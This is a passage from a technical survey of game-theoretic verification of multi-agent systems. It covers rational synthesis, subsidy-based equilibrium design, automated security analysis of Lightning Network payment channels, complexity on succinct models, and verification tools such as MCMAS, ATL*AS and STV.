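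Limiting memory also helps with deterministic strategies. Hyland and colleagues show that E-Nash is PSPACE-complete if each strategy may use only a number of memory states that is polynomial in the size of the game. Preventing agents from observing one another's actions does not help in this way, because they can still remember an unlimited history of states. Membership is decidable in all the cases Hyland and colleagues consider, so a designer can test a candidate profile even where no algorithm could find one.

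For goals that must hold almost surely, unlimited storage in the system itself can make verification undecidable. *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* (2023) examines agents that communicate over unreliable channels holding any number of undelivered messages. It shows that checking LTL properties in the core is undecidable for such systems, although the problem is decidable for a class of simpler goals that includes reaching or avoiding a state. Real channels have finite buffers, which makes the model finite and the problem decidable, but each additional message a buffer can hold multiplies the number of states.

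## Designing and certifying rules that withstand self-interest

A designer who dislikes a system's equilibria can change its rules. On the shared channel, endless collisions are an equilibrium because each agent can block the other. Suppose we add an arbiter, a component that gives the agents alternate turns and blocks anything an agent sends outside its own turn. If agent 1 sends in its turn, the next state is s1, and if it waits, the next state is idle, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2's turns work in the same way. Every Nash equilibrium now satisfies both goals:

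1. By sending in all its turns, agent i achieves GF sᵢ whatever the other agent does.
2. If GF sᵢ fails under some strategy profile, agent i gains by switching to this strategy, so the profile is not a Nash equilibrium.
3. Hence GF s1 and GF s2 hold in every Nash equilibrium.

The result is not vacuous, because it is an equilibrium for both agents to send in all their turns.

Only step 1 depends on the channel. In any system where each agent can force its own goal, all goals hold in every equilibrium, so one ATL* check per agent replaces the search for equilibria. All goals also hold in every outcome in the core, because an agent whose goal fails could deviate alone and achieve it. The arbiter also works for agents that want the highest possible average number of successes per step. Each agent can guarantee itself a success in half of all steps and has no other turns in which to succeed,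 so both average exactly 1/2 in every equilibrium.

The drawbacks are that a turn is wasted when its owner has nothing to send, and that the designer needs the authority to install an arbiter. Many designers control only one participant or can only offer payments.

### Building one participant

Rational synthesis constructs a strategy for one participant, called the system, assuming that the others pursue known goals. In the original definition by Fisman and colleagues, the input is an LTL goal φ₀ for the system and a goal for each other agent, and the output is a strategy for every participant. The resulting run must satisfy φ₀, and the other agents' strategies must form an equilibrium when the system's strategy is fixed.

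In one example, two agents share files. Each wants to download infinitely often but can download only in steps where the other uploads, and neither gains anything by uploading. Agent 0 cannot force its goal. But suppose it always tries to download, uploads in the first step, and after that uploads exactly when agent 1 uploaded in the previous step. Agent 1 can then download infinitely often only if it uploads infinitely often, so in pursuing its own goal it also satisfies agent 0's.

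The definition assumes that the other agents will follow the strategies suggested to them. Fisman and colleagues have in mind something like a published technical standard, which programmers expect each other to implement and have no reason to depart from if it is an equilibrium. However, the definition also accepts a much worse design, in which agent 0 never uploads. Agent 1 then fails whatever it does, so all its strategies are in equilibrium, including uploading forever, which a real agent 1 would have no reason to choose.

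Kupferman and Perelli, together with Moshe Vardi, therefore added a non-cooperative form, in which the output is a strategy for the system alone and φ₀ must hold in every equilibrium among the others. Copying agent 1 passes this test and never uploading fails it. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) calls the two forms optimistic and pessimistic. In Strategy Logic, with N short for "no agent other than the system gains by deviating alone", they differ as follows:

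- cooperative: ∃x₀ ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (N ∧ φ₀)
- non-cooperative: ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∀xₙ (N → φ₀)

Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals, as is ordinary synthesis. A system strategy that leaves the other agents without any equilibrium satisfies the non-cooperative condition vacuously, as with A-Nash.

On the shared channel, agent 1 has a non-cooperative solution even without an arbiter. It sends in odd steps and waits in even ones, but if agent 2 ever sends in an odd step, agent 1 sends in every step from then on. Agent 2 can get infinitely many messages through only by never sending in odd steps, and then agent 1 gets through in all of them. Every rational response therefore satisfies GF s1, which agent 1 cannot force against a hostile opponent. This works only if agent 1 commits first and agent 2 adapts. If agent 2 has already committed to sending in every step, their messages collide forever.

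Finding a strategy can be much harder than checking one. Bruyère and Raskin (2024), in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, compare the tasks for turn-based games in which each agent has to reach a target and the others respond with a Nash equilibrium:

| Task | Agents want to reach their targets | Agents want to do so at the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check a given strategy | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
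| Cooperative synthesis | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Non-cooperative synthesis | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-hard, perhaps undecidable |

The open case in the last row concerns systems that face two or more other agents. An exponential-time algorithm exists for systems that face only one. All these results assume that costs are never negative; synthesis is undecidable if they can be.

### Paying agents to behave

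A designer who cannot replace the agents' programs may still be able to change their payoffs. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib et al., 2021) studies this problem for agents with mean-payoff goals and finite memory. A subsidy scheme κ pays agent i an extra natural-number amount κᵢ(s) whenever the system is in state s. The cost of the scheme is the sum of these amounts over all agents and states, and it must not exceed a budget β. A scheme weakly implements a property φ if at least one Nash equilibrium of the subsidised game satisfies φ. It strongly implements φ if the subsidised game has a Nash equilibrium and all its equilibria satisfy φ.

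In the original channel, an agent earns 1 in each step in which its message gets through. The designer can ensure that collisions cease in every equilibrium by paying agent 1 a subsidy of 1 in state s2. Agent 1 then earns 1 in s1 and s2 and nothing in the other two states. Whatever fixed strategy agent 2 has, agent 1 can earn 1 in every step by always doing the opposite, so it must average 1 in every equilibrium. Agents with finite memory eventually repeat themselves, and the part they repeat cannot contain a collision, because that would bring agent 1's average below 1. An equilibrium does exist, for example the one in which agent 2 always sends and agent 1 always waits.

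The subsidy does not make the agents share the channel, because agent 1 may still send forever while agent 2 waits. The budget limits the rates in the scheme rather than the total paid, so if agent 2 always sends and agent 1 always waits, the designer pays 1 in every step forever.

With two agents, four states and a budget of 10, there are 43,758 possible schemes. Trying them all soon becomes impractical as these numbers grow, but each scheme is short, so an algorithm can guess one and then analyse the resulting game. Weak implementation is PSPACE-complete for LTL properties and NP-complete for GR(1) properties. E-Nash for mean-payoff agents without subsidies has the same complexity in both cases. Strong implementation is also PSPACE-complete for LTL, but it is Σ₂P-complete for GR(1). Σ₂P covers questions of the form "is there an x that works for every y?", where x is the scheme and y a possible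 equilibrium.

Economists use the term mechanism design for the broader task of inventing a game whose rational outcomes are desirable. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)* (2024) points out that in equilibrium design the game already exists and the designer can change only the incentives. The designer tries to raise a payoff for the whole system in either the best or the worst equilibrium.

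### Closing a payment channel

A group centred on TU Wien in Vienna has used automated reasoning to check incentives in the Lightning Network, a payment system built on Bitcoin. Bitcoin can process only tens of transactions per second. In the Lightning Network, two parties lock money into a joint account, called a payment channel, and then pay each other by signing new divisions of the balance. Only the channel's opening and closing go onto the blockchain, Bitcoin's public ledger. One party could cheat by closing the channel with an old division that gave them more money. The victim then has a limited time to prove this and take the whole balance, but must pay a transaction fee f to do so.

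Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols*, modelled the closing phase as a finite tree of moves, in which the players take turns and see everything that has happened. A player's payoff is the money it receives minus the money it deserves, with small adjustments for conveniences such as not having to wait. The path that follows the protocol is secure if it has three properties:

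- Weak immunity: a player who follows the protocol never ends up with a negative payoff, whatever the others do.
- Collusion resilience: no group smaller than the whole can raise its members' total payoff by deviating.
- Practicality: the path is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Collusion resilience depends on the colluders' total payoff because they may share their profits or be the same person. In one of the paper's examples, three players get 1 each, but players 1 and 3 can jointly change their own payoffs to 5 and −2. Player 3 would refuse if each kept its own payoff, but their total rises from 2 to 3, so player 1 can compensate player 3 and both gain.

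Rain and colleagues proved by hand that closing the account with both signatures is secure under certain conditions, mainly that each party's balance is at least f. If A's balance is smaller than f, punishing A costs B more than it brings in. A can then post an old division, and B loses money whether or not it responds. Practitioners already suspected this, and Rain and colleagues advise never letting the other party's balance fall below f.

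Hand analysis becomes impractical quickly. The closing game has only 221 nodes but about 16 trillion strategy profiles. Brugger, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *CheckMate*, automated the work with a tool of that name. It keeps balances and fees as symbols, so one proof covers all amounts that meet the stated assumptions. The tool proceeds as follows:

1. It represents each action by a variable that is true if the player chooses the action, and requires exactly one choice at each turn and honest choices along the honest path.
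2. It adds the security property as a set of inequalities between payoffs.
3. It passes everything to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a mixture of logical and arithmetic constraints.
4. If the solver fails because it does not know which of two amounts is larger, such as a balance and the fee, the tool splits the problem into cases and tries again.

A solution gives a strategy that establishes the property. If no solution exists, the tool can list the attacks and compute the weakest additional assumption that would rule them out. For closing, it computed the known condition that both balances must be at least f. For practicality, it found a weaker condition than the one in the hand proof.

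### Routing a payment

Two parties without a joint account can pay each other through intermediaries, each of whom earns a fee. The recipient creates a secret, and every party on the route locks money that the next one can claim by presenting the secret in time. The secret then travels back from the recipient to the sender and releases one payment after another.

In the Wormhole attack, two colluding intermediaries pass the secret directly to each other, skipping an honest intermediary between them. They take its fee, and the honest intermediary has locked up its money for nothing. Security researchers already knew of this attack, but CheckMate identified it automatically in a simplified five-player model, as one of 16 counterexamples to collusion resilience. No choice of amounts and fees rules out the attacks, so the protocol has to change. Rain and colleagues show how to model Fulgor, a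 variant of the routing protocol that prevents the Wormhole attack.

A recipient can also refuse to continue, which leaves everybody's money locked until the time limits expire. This is known as griefing, and it violates weak immunity because honest players temporarily lose the use of their money. Brugger and colleagues therefore introduced weaker immunity, which rules out only actual losses.

Rain, Brugger and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security*, measured a faster version of the tool on these models and on a small auction:

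| Model | Players | Nodes | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing | 2 | 221 | secure with both signatures; closing alone is not practical | 0.34 |
| Routing, complete | 3 | 21,688 | only weaker immunity holds | 6.83 |
| Routing, unlocking phase | 5 | 36,113 | open to the Wormhole attack | 10.85 |
| Auction | 4 | 92 | auctioneer and a bidder can collude | 0.11 |

The prototype had needed 243 seconds for complete routing on the same machine. But the number of players remains the main obstacle. Adding a fourth player enlarges the complete routing model from 21,688 nodes to 144,342,306. In *Divide and Conquer*, Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues (2025) could not fit the larger model into their 200 gigabytes of available disk space.

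The new version of CheckMate analyses the game tree in pieces. To test weak immunity for one player, it works upwards from the leaves, much like the ATL algorithm. Where that player moves, at least one branch must be safe, and on the honest path the honest branch must be safe. Where another player moves, all branches must be safe. For the four-player model, the program generated 1,440 subtrees one at a time, analysed each and kept only the result, which left a tree of 1,836 nodes. As with three players, only weaker immunity holds.

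These proofs cover only what is in the game tree, and Brugger and colleagues write that modelling a protocol takes considerable expertise. The closing model assumes that Bitcoin's miners, who decide which transactions enter the blockchain, always accept the proof of cheating, so the security result does not cover a cheater who bribes them to reject it. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) argues that analysing protocols in isolation often misses such problems, and proposes modelling the application, the network and the miners' consensus as interacting games.

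### Auctions

The auction in the table fails because the auctioneer can help one bidder get the item, and no restriction on the amounts prevents this. Auction theorists usually assume that the auctioneer is honest and study whether the bidders will be honest too. An auction is truthful if no bidder can gain by misstating how much it values the item.

The standard example is the sealed-bid second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth v to a bidder and the highest rival bid is h. If v is greater than h, bidding v earns a profit of v − h, and any other bid either earns the same profit or loses the item. If v is less than h, bidding v earns nothing, and the only way to win is to pay more than the item is worth. Bidding v is therefore best whatever the others do, for any number of bidders. The argument does not extend to eBay,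 where bidders can see the price change and respond.

Maubert, Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel showed in 2021 that a model checker can test such properties for a given mechanism with finitely many bidders and possible bids. They used a quantitative version of Strategy Logic, in which formulas have numerical values, and proved that model checking for this logic needs only polynomial memory.

Proofs that hold for any number of bidders require a different method. In their 2015 work on relational refinement types, Barthe and colleagues treated a mechanism as a program. Truthfulness is then a property of two runs of the program that differ only in one agent's report, which is true in one run and arbitrary in the other. Their type system, a set of rules that a computer applies to the program text, can certify that the agent does at least as well in the truthful run.

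### Fair exchange

When strangers exchange goods online, whoever delivers first may get nothing in return. A trusted third party can enforce the exchange, and many protocols call on one only if somebody complains. Without a trusted party, no protocol can guarantee fairness in every run. Brice and colleagues therefore settle for strong secure equilibria, in which no coalition can harm an outsider without harming one of its own members.

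In one example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each have an endless supply of items for the other two. If Alice and Bob exchanged items directly, one of them could take an item and give nothing back. Instead, each pair exchanges items through the third agent, and everybody stops dealing with anyone who breaks the rules. If Charlie helps Alice cheat Bob, Bob stops dealing with both. Alice gains an item, but Charlie gains nothing and loses all future exchanges with Bob, so Charlie has no reason to help.

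This reasoning depends on the exchanges continuing indefinitely, since Charlie would have nothing to lose before an exchange known to be the last. It also leaves out bribes, because a strong secure equilibrium treats each coalition member's goal separately. Collusion resilience adds up the colluders' payoffs, so it allows for Alice compensating Charlie.

For finite games with any number of agents, Brice and colleagues give algorithms that decide whether a protocol is safe in this sense and whether a safe protocol exists. According to Brice, deciding whether a strong secure equilibrium with a given outcome exists is EXPTIME-complete when parity automata describe the agents' goals. The model can also include the communication network as an additional agent. Because the network cannot be harmed, it can join any coalition, and a safe protocol must withstand those coalitions too.

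## Why the cost grows with compact models

Adding a fourth player made CheckMate's model of Lightning routing more than 6,000 times larger, although the protocol's rules stayed the same. Verification researchers call this growth state explosion. It affects almost every algorithm described so far, because most of the running times depend on the size of a model that lists every state, while engineers describe systems compactly with rules and programs.

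### Counting states and strategies

A succinct model uses Boolean variables to describe a system's state and formulas to specify which actions each agent may take and how the variables change. With n variables, the system can have up to 2ⁿ states. Suppose each agent on the shared channel has a flag for whether it has a message waiting. Each further agent then adds a few lines to the description but doubles the number of states. With 40 agents, the flags alone have about a trillion combinations.

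The number of strategies grows even faster. An agent with three actions and 50 distinguishable observations has 3⁵⁰ memoryless strategies, or about 7 × 10²³. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 23 million years. Fifty observations is few for a succinct model, where an agent that sees just ten variables can have 1,024. If that agent has three actions, the number of its memoryless strategies is 489 digits long.

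A strategy needs one entry for each observation, so on a succinct model even a single strategy can be exponentially longer than the system's description. This undermines the guess-and-check method for agents with imperfect information, because the guessed strategy can be too long to write down.

### From explicit to succinct input

An algorithm can always expand a succinct model into an explicit one, which lists every state and transition, and then proceed as before, but the expansion adds an exponential to the running time. A cleverer algorithm might avoid the expansion. The table shows how far this is possible in the worst case, based on results collected or proved by He and colleagues. Coalition logic is the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is X. In the rows with partial observation, strategies are uniform and memoryless.

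| Logic | Agents observe | Explicit model | Succinct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition logic | everything | polynomial time | PSPACE |
| ATL | everything | polynomial time | EXPTIME |
| Coalition logic, objective ability | part of the state | polynomial time | PSPACE |
| Coalition logic, subjective ability | part of the state | between NP and Δ₂P | P^NEXP |
| ATL | part of the state | Δ₂P | P^NEXP |
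| ATL* | part of the state | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Epistemic Strategy Logic | part of the state | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

All problems in the last column are complete for their classes. Two of these classes build on NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP. For a problem in NEXP, every "yes" answer has evidence of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. P^NEXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can repeatedly call a solver for NEXP problems. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time and a polynomial number of switches between "there is" and "for every", each of which can range over exponentially long objects such as strategies.

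Checking a coalition logic formula takes only polynomial memory because the truth of a formula with k nested operators depends only on the next k steps. The checker can try the possible actions one after another, storing only one n-bit state per step. In ATL, the goal of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ may be 2ⁿ steps away, for instance if the variables form a binary counter. Checking whether A can reach such a goal against opponents who can react at every step takes exponential time.

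With partial observation, how hard it is to check a single step depends on whether ability is objective or subjective. For objective ability, only the coalition's actions in the current state matter, and any choice of these actions can be extended to a uniform strategy, so partial observation makes no difference. For subjective ability, the strategy must also work in every other state that some member considers possible. There can be exponentially many of these states, and another member may see something different in each one, so even a one-step plan may have to be exponentially long.

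Model checking is harder for ATL* than for ATL on explicit models because the automaton for an LTL formula can be exponentially large. On a succinct model, the state graph is already exponentially large, and combining it with the automaton still gives a graph of exponential size. Model checking is therefore in P^NEXP for both logics.

For epistemic Strategy Logic, the proof represents Boolean functions as strategies. An agent observes the values of k variables and answers true or false, so its memoryless strategy is the truth table of a function with k arguments. A formula can state that there is a function f such that for every function g some condition holds, and so on through further functions. Deciding such statements is complete for AEXP(poly). The hardness result holds even without the operators for knowledge or U.

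### Correcting the result for ATL

An earlier paper by Huang, Chen and Su classified ATL and ATL* with imperfect information as NEXP-complete on succinct models. In October 2026, He and colleagues found errors in both halves of the proof. The argument that the problem is at least as hard as NEXP used a formula of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X f, which belongs to coalition logic with objective ability and can be checked with only polynomial memory. The argument that the problem is no harder than NEXP relied on a computation that switches many times between "there is" and "for every", which NEXP does not allow.

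The correct class is P^NEXP. A strategy is evidence that a coalition can achieve its goal, but there is no comparable evidence that a coalition has no strategy, and ATL formulas can combine both kinds of claim by nesting and negating coalition operators. The new algorithm expands the model and evaluates the formula from the inside out. For each coalition operator, it uses one batch of queries to check, for each state, whether some uniform strategy works there. The number of batches is at most the length of the formula, and a known theorem places computations of this kind in P^NEXP.

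The proof that the problem is also P^NEXP-hard starts from a puzzle about binary strings. A string is a solution if there are Boolean functions that, together with it, satisfy a given formula. Given that a solution exists, the task is to decide whether the largest one, read as a binary number, ends in 1. One can find its digits from left to right. The first digit is 1 if any solution starts with 1. The second is 1 if any solution starts with the first digit followed by 1, and so on, so the test for each digit depends on the digits already found.

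The proof turns the puzzle into a game with one stage for each digit:

1. At stage i, the coalition claims values for all earlier digits, sets digit i to 1, and supplies the remaining digits and the functions.
2. An opponent either tests whether the result is a solution or challenges an earlier digit j.
3. If the coalition claimed that digit j is 1, play moves to stage j, where the coalition must justify the claim in the same way.
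4. If the coalition claimed that digit j is 0, the ATL formula requires that the coalition have no winning strategy from stage j.

Suppose the solutions are 01 and 10. The largest is 10, which ends in 0, so the coalition should lose from stage 2. If it claims that the first digit is 0, it can supply 01, which passes the test. The opponent then challenges the 0. The coalition could have won from stage 1 by supplying 10, so the claim fails. If it claims instead that the first digit is 1, it has to supply 11, which is not a solution.

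The correction hardly affects running times, since the obvious method of trying all strategies takes doubly exponential time under either classification. It matters more for how tools are built, because a tool cannot efficiently translate every ATL formula into a single search for one strategy unless NEXP and P^NEXP are equal.

### Which limits could still fall

No algorithm can overcome the undecidability of ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall, the non-elementary complexity of full Strategy Logic with perfect recall, or the EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME lower bounds.

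These lower bounds rest on a classic argument about programs that examine other programs. One task is to run a given program on its own text for up to 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text, and then give the opposite answer. A program that solved this task in far fewer steps would, when given its own text, have to output the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Some problems solvable in exponential time therefore have no polynomial-time solution, and an EXPTIME-complete problem is at least as hard as any of them. The same argument works for doubly exponential time and for every higher tower of exponentials.

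Completeness for NP, Δ₂P or PSPACE is weaker evidence of difficulty, because nobody has proved that these classes are larger than P. If P equalled NP, model checking ATL with imperfect information and no recall would take only polynomial time on explicit models. It would still take exponential time on succinct models, because P^NEXP would equal EXPTIME.

P versus NP remains open, but in November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP differs from VNP, a simpler, algebraic counterpart of the claim that P differs from NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that computer scientists had regarded this as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

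The Exponential Time Hypothesis, another widely used assumption, turned out to be false. 3-SAT asks whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, with at most three variables per condition, can all be satisfied at once. The hypothesis implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾, where the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives such an algorithm, with a computer-checked proof. OpenAI had also announced one. Lower bounds that depend on the hypothesis are therefore no longer justified. The classifications in the table do not depend on it, and P can still differ from NP, because a running time such as 2 to the power n/log n is below 2ⁿ but far above any polynomial.

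The refutation brings no practical speed-up so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm does nothing but exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Faster algorithms for parity and mean-payoff games

Checking ATL* formulas and finding equilibria both involve solving parity games. When agents maximise long-run averages, finding equilibria involves solving mean-payoff games. For decades, nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for either kind of game or proved that either was hard to solve.

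Researchers found the first quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games in 2017. A quasi-polynomial running time, such as n to the power log₂ n, has an exponent that grows only like a power of log n. For n = 1,000, this example is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10⁹ for n³ and 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. The methods developed for parity games did not carry over to mean-payoff games.

In October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model produced quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games with and without chance. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists them alongside its results on parity games. At about the same time, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reached similar results by a more general method.

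Their method addresses a weakness of value iteration, which can converge slowly. In a game with d states and discounted payoffs, each round of updates turns a list x of d estimated values into a new list f(x). The true values are the only list that f leaves unchanged. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − γ, where γ depends on the game and can be exponentially small. If γ = 2⁻⁵⁰, the standard bound for an accuracy of one millionth is about 10¹⁶ rounds.

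The new algorithm instead keeps a d-dimensional cube that contains the true values. In each round, it moves one of the two faces in every dimension inwards by an eighth of the cube's width. After 104 rounds, a cube that started with width 1 is less than a millionth wide, whatever γ is. The difficult part is choosing faces that can move without excluding the true values. To do so, the algorithm divides the dimensions in half and solves a smaller problem for each half. This gives advice that is reliable only when the true value lies extremely close to a face. Combining many pieces of this advice by majority vote, a machine-learning technique called boosting, makes it reliable enough to move the faces.

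Known reductions extend the result to parity games and to turn-based games with chance, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. For discounted games with simultaneous moves, the method approximates the values in quasi-polynomial time.

### Are these games now in P?

In November 2026, OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method already took polynomial time, but it performs more arithmetic operations when the input numbers have more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

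This does not by itself give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity or mean-payoff games. Schewe, in *From Parity and Payoff Games to Linear Programming*, shows how to translate such games into linear programs. The obstacle is that one player maximises while the other minimises, and a linear program can do only one of these. Schewe replaces the maximum of several numbers t₁, …, tₖ by

log_b(bᵗ¹ + … + bᵗᵏ),

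which is slightly too large, but by so little that the answer stays the same if b is large enough. Using powers of b as the variables then makes all the constraints linear.

An edge with weight w receives the coefficient bʷ, which can be enormous. In a game with ten states, two choices in each and a weight of one million, this coefficient has about three million digits. In general, the number of digits can grow exponentially with the length of the game's description. Each arithmetic operation may therefore take exponential time, even if the new algorithm needs few of them.

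Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a different result that does settle the question, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information. Asadi and Chatterjee still described the existence of such an algorithm for these turn-based games with chance as an open problem. The result puts parity games and mean-payoff games, with or without chance, in P through the reductions that Soleymani and Farina describe. It does not cover games with simultaneous moves, such as the channel on which each agent can transmit once.

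### What a verifier would gain

A faster method for finding equilibria would probably save current tools little time. EVE spent most of its time constructing the parity game, so even an instant method would have made it less than twice as fast. That speedup would not have offset the slowdown from adding a single replica to the gossip protocol. Existing parity-game solvers also tend to be fast in practice, including some whose worst-case running time is exponential.

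The October algorithms seem unlikely to replace them soon. The bound that Soleymani and Farina prove is

(log 1/(γε))^(C log² d),

where ε is the required accuracy and C is a constant they do not specify. Even with C = 1, a game with 1,000 states and a value of 50 inside the outer brackets gives about 10¹⁶⁹ operations. The real number may be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Polynomial-time algorithms have more to offer for large explicit games with very large weights, because the running time of many older methods for mean-payoff games grows in proportion to the largest weight.

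When a model is succinct, even a faster game solver has to handle an exponentially large game. A model with 60 Boolean variables can have 2⁶⁰ states, and a program that visited each state once, at a billion per second, would take more than 36 years.

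## Methods for larger systems and how far they reach

To avoid visiting the 2⁶⁰ states of such a model one at a time, a program can process many states together, leave out details, or examine one agent at a time. These methods differ in how much work they save and in whether both their "yes" and "no" answers are reliable.

### Diagrams instead of lists

Symbolic model checking represents a whole set of states by a single data structure, usually a binary decision diagram. The diagram is a flow chart that tests the model's variables in a fixed order and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". It contains identical parts only once and omits tests that don't affect the result. Suppose 40 agents each have a flag that is up when a message is waiting. About 550 billion states have an even number of flags up, but the diagram for this set needs only 79 tests, because after each flag it only has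 to distinguish an even count so far from an odd one.

The saving depends on the set of states and on the order of the tests. For the set of states in which two rows of 20 flags match, a diagram that compares the rows flag by flag needs 60 tests. One that tests the whole first row before the second needs about three million, because it needs a separate path for every possible first row.

The ATL algorithm also works on diagrams. To compute Pre(A, T), the tool finds all transitions that lead outside T and discards every joint action of A that has such a transition. The result is the set of states where A still has a joint action left. The computation each operation requires depends on the size of the diagrams, not directly on the number of states. The answers are exact, so "yes" and "no" are equally reliable.

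MCMAS is the best-known tool of this kind for multi-agent systems. According to Gao and colleagues, it was the first to check ATL formulas with operators for knowledge. Researchers later extended it to Strategy Logic as MCMAS-SLK and, for the one-goal fragment, MCMAS-SL[1G].

*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a tool of the same name for full ATL*. The tool represents the system and the formula's parity automaton as decision diagrams and solves the resulting parity game with a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The paper compares it with MCMAS-SL[1G] on a scheduler for processes that compete for a resource. The formula requires that each process can ensure on its own that it never waits forever. The table gives running times in seconds.

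| Processes | States | MCMAS-SL[1G] | ATL\*AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 21 | 3.96 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 49 | 234 | 3.17 |
| 5 | 113 | 4,339 | 6.85 |
| 6 | 257 | 60,851 | 21.40 |

For six processes, the new tool was about 2,800 times faster. The tools use different automata as well as different game solvers, so the comparison does not show how much of the speedup came from the quasi-polynomial algorithm.

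Much larger models can be checked if every run ends after finitely many steps. An ordinary finite automaton can then replace the parity automaton, and the coalition only has to avoid ending in a state where the formula is unsatisfied. In a test where agents had to bring a counter to its maximum, ATL\*AS handled over three million states in less than an hour and a half. A version that listed the states explicitly took more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000. But the tool can fail on a long formula even when the model is small. With about 1,000 states, it handled a formula that nested 18 events, but at 19, all three programs that it uses to translate formulas into automata ran out of resources.

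ATL\*AS assumes that agents see the complete state. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli worked around this in a model of an attack on five servers. Two defenders share a budget. Each has a suspicion level for every server, based on what it has observed there, and these levels limit the actions it may take. The defenders needed a budget of 10 to 14, depending on how observations translate into suspicion, to ensure that no server remained compromised after ten steps. Their strategies can still use hidden information to choose among the permitted actions, so real defenders under the same rules might need a larger budget.

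### Bounding the answer from both sides

Decision diagrams compress sets of states but do not reduce the number of strategies. If agents see only part of the state and have no recall, exact checking has to search through uniform strategies. MCMAS took 2.4 hours for a card game with just 346 states.

Jamroga, Knapik, Kurpiewski and Mikulski developed a less computationally demanding method, which computes two bounds. Kurpiewski's *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (2025) describes the method and the tool that implements it, STV ("StraTegic Verifier").

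- The upper bound comes from the ordinary ATL algorithm, which lets the agents see everything. If the coalition cannot achieve its goal even then, it cannot do so with less information, so a "no" is certain.
- The lower bound adds a group of states that look alike only if one action works in the whole group. In a refined version, the agents may also repeat this action for several steps while they remain in the group. The chosen actions form a uniform strategy, so a "yes" is certain.

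If the upper bound gives "yes" and the lower bound gives "no", the answer is unknown. This happens with the sender that does not know which of two frequencies the receiver listens on. Without recall, it has no strategy that is sure to deliver the message, but it has one if the model includes a visible flag that goes up after the first transmission. The bounds are the same in both models, so they don't show whether the sender has such a strategy.

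The method worked well on bridge endgames, where Kurpiewski tested whether the declarer has a strategy to win most of the tricks. The two bounds agreed on every deal. The first implementation took almost two and a half hours to compute the lower bound for a deal with five cards per player and 2.4 million states. A version in C++ with better data structures took three seconds. The largest deal, a single handmade one with six cards per player and 70 million states, took 75 minutes, most of it spent building the model. Random deals of the same size exhausted the computer's memory.

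How often the bounds agree depends more on what the agents know than on the model's size. In a variant of bridge with an absent-minded declarer, the bounds agreed on 80% of deals with three cards per player, but on only 35% without the refined lower bound. For drones that cannot tell some locations apart, the bounds never agreed, even on models with 330 states. They agreed in every case for a model of devices that train machine-learning models together while an intruder impersonates one of them. With five agents and 94 million states, the intruder could keep at least one device's model below a given quality, but could not do this to all the devices' models.

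### Selene and the coercer

Kurpiewski also examined Selene, an internet-voting protocol designed to let voters check that their votes were counted and still mislead a coercer about how they voted. The coercer demands votes for one candidate and wants to know who disobeyed. Four formulas express versions of this goal, such as learning only that somebody disobeyed or identifying a person who did.

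With seven configurations of the protocol, this gave 28 cases. The bounds settled 10 of them and MCMAS settled 8 others within its two-hour limit, leaving 10 open. MCMAS solved the smallest models, which had up to 16,777 states and on which the bounds disagreed. The bounds settled some models with up to 596,577 states.

The largest model has two voters, and the coercer pressures both. If both disobey, the coercer can tell because the published result shows no votes for its candidate. But it has no strategy that always identifies a disobedient voter when at least one disobeys.

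Such a "no" means only that no strategy succeeds in all circumstances, so Kurpiewski counted the situations in which the coercer does succeed. In one version with three candidates, the lower bound showed that the coercer could identify a disobedient voter in at least 384 of the 864 situations that can arise just after the votes are published.

### Searching for a strategy directly

When the bounds disagree, a tool can try to construct a strategy. STV includes a search that extends a partial strategy step by step and abandons it if another one is at least as good. On the drone models with 330 states, the search found a winning strategy in 90% of cases, in nine seconds on average. On models with about 10,000 states, it ran out of time after 90 seconds. In a benchmark where workers from two castles attack a third, it took 1.5 seconds on a case where MCMAS spent more than three and a half hours.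 Any strategy it finds proves that the answer is "yes", but if it runs out of time, the answer remains unknown.

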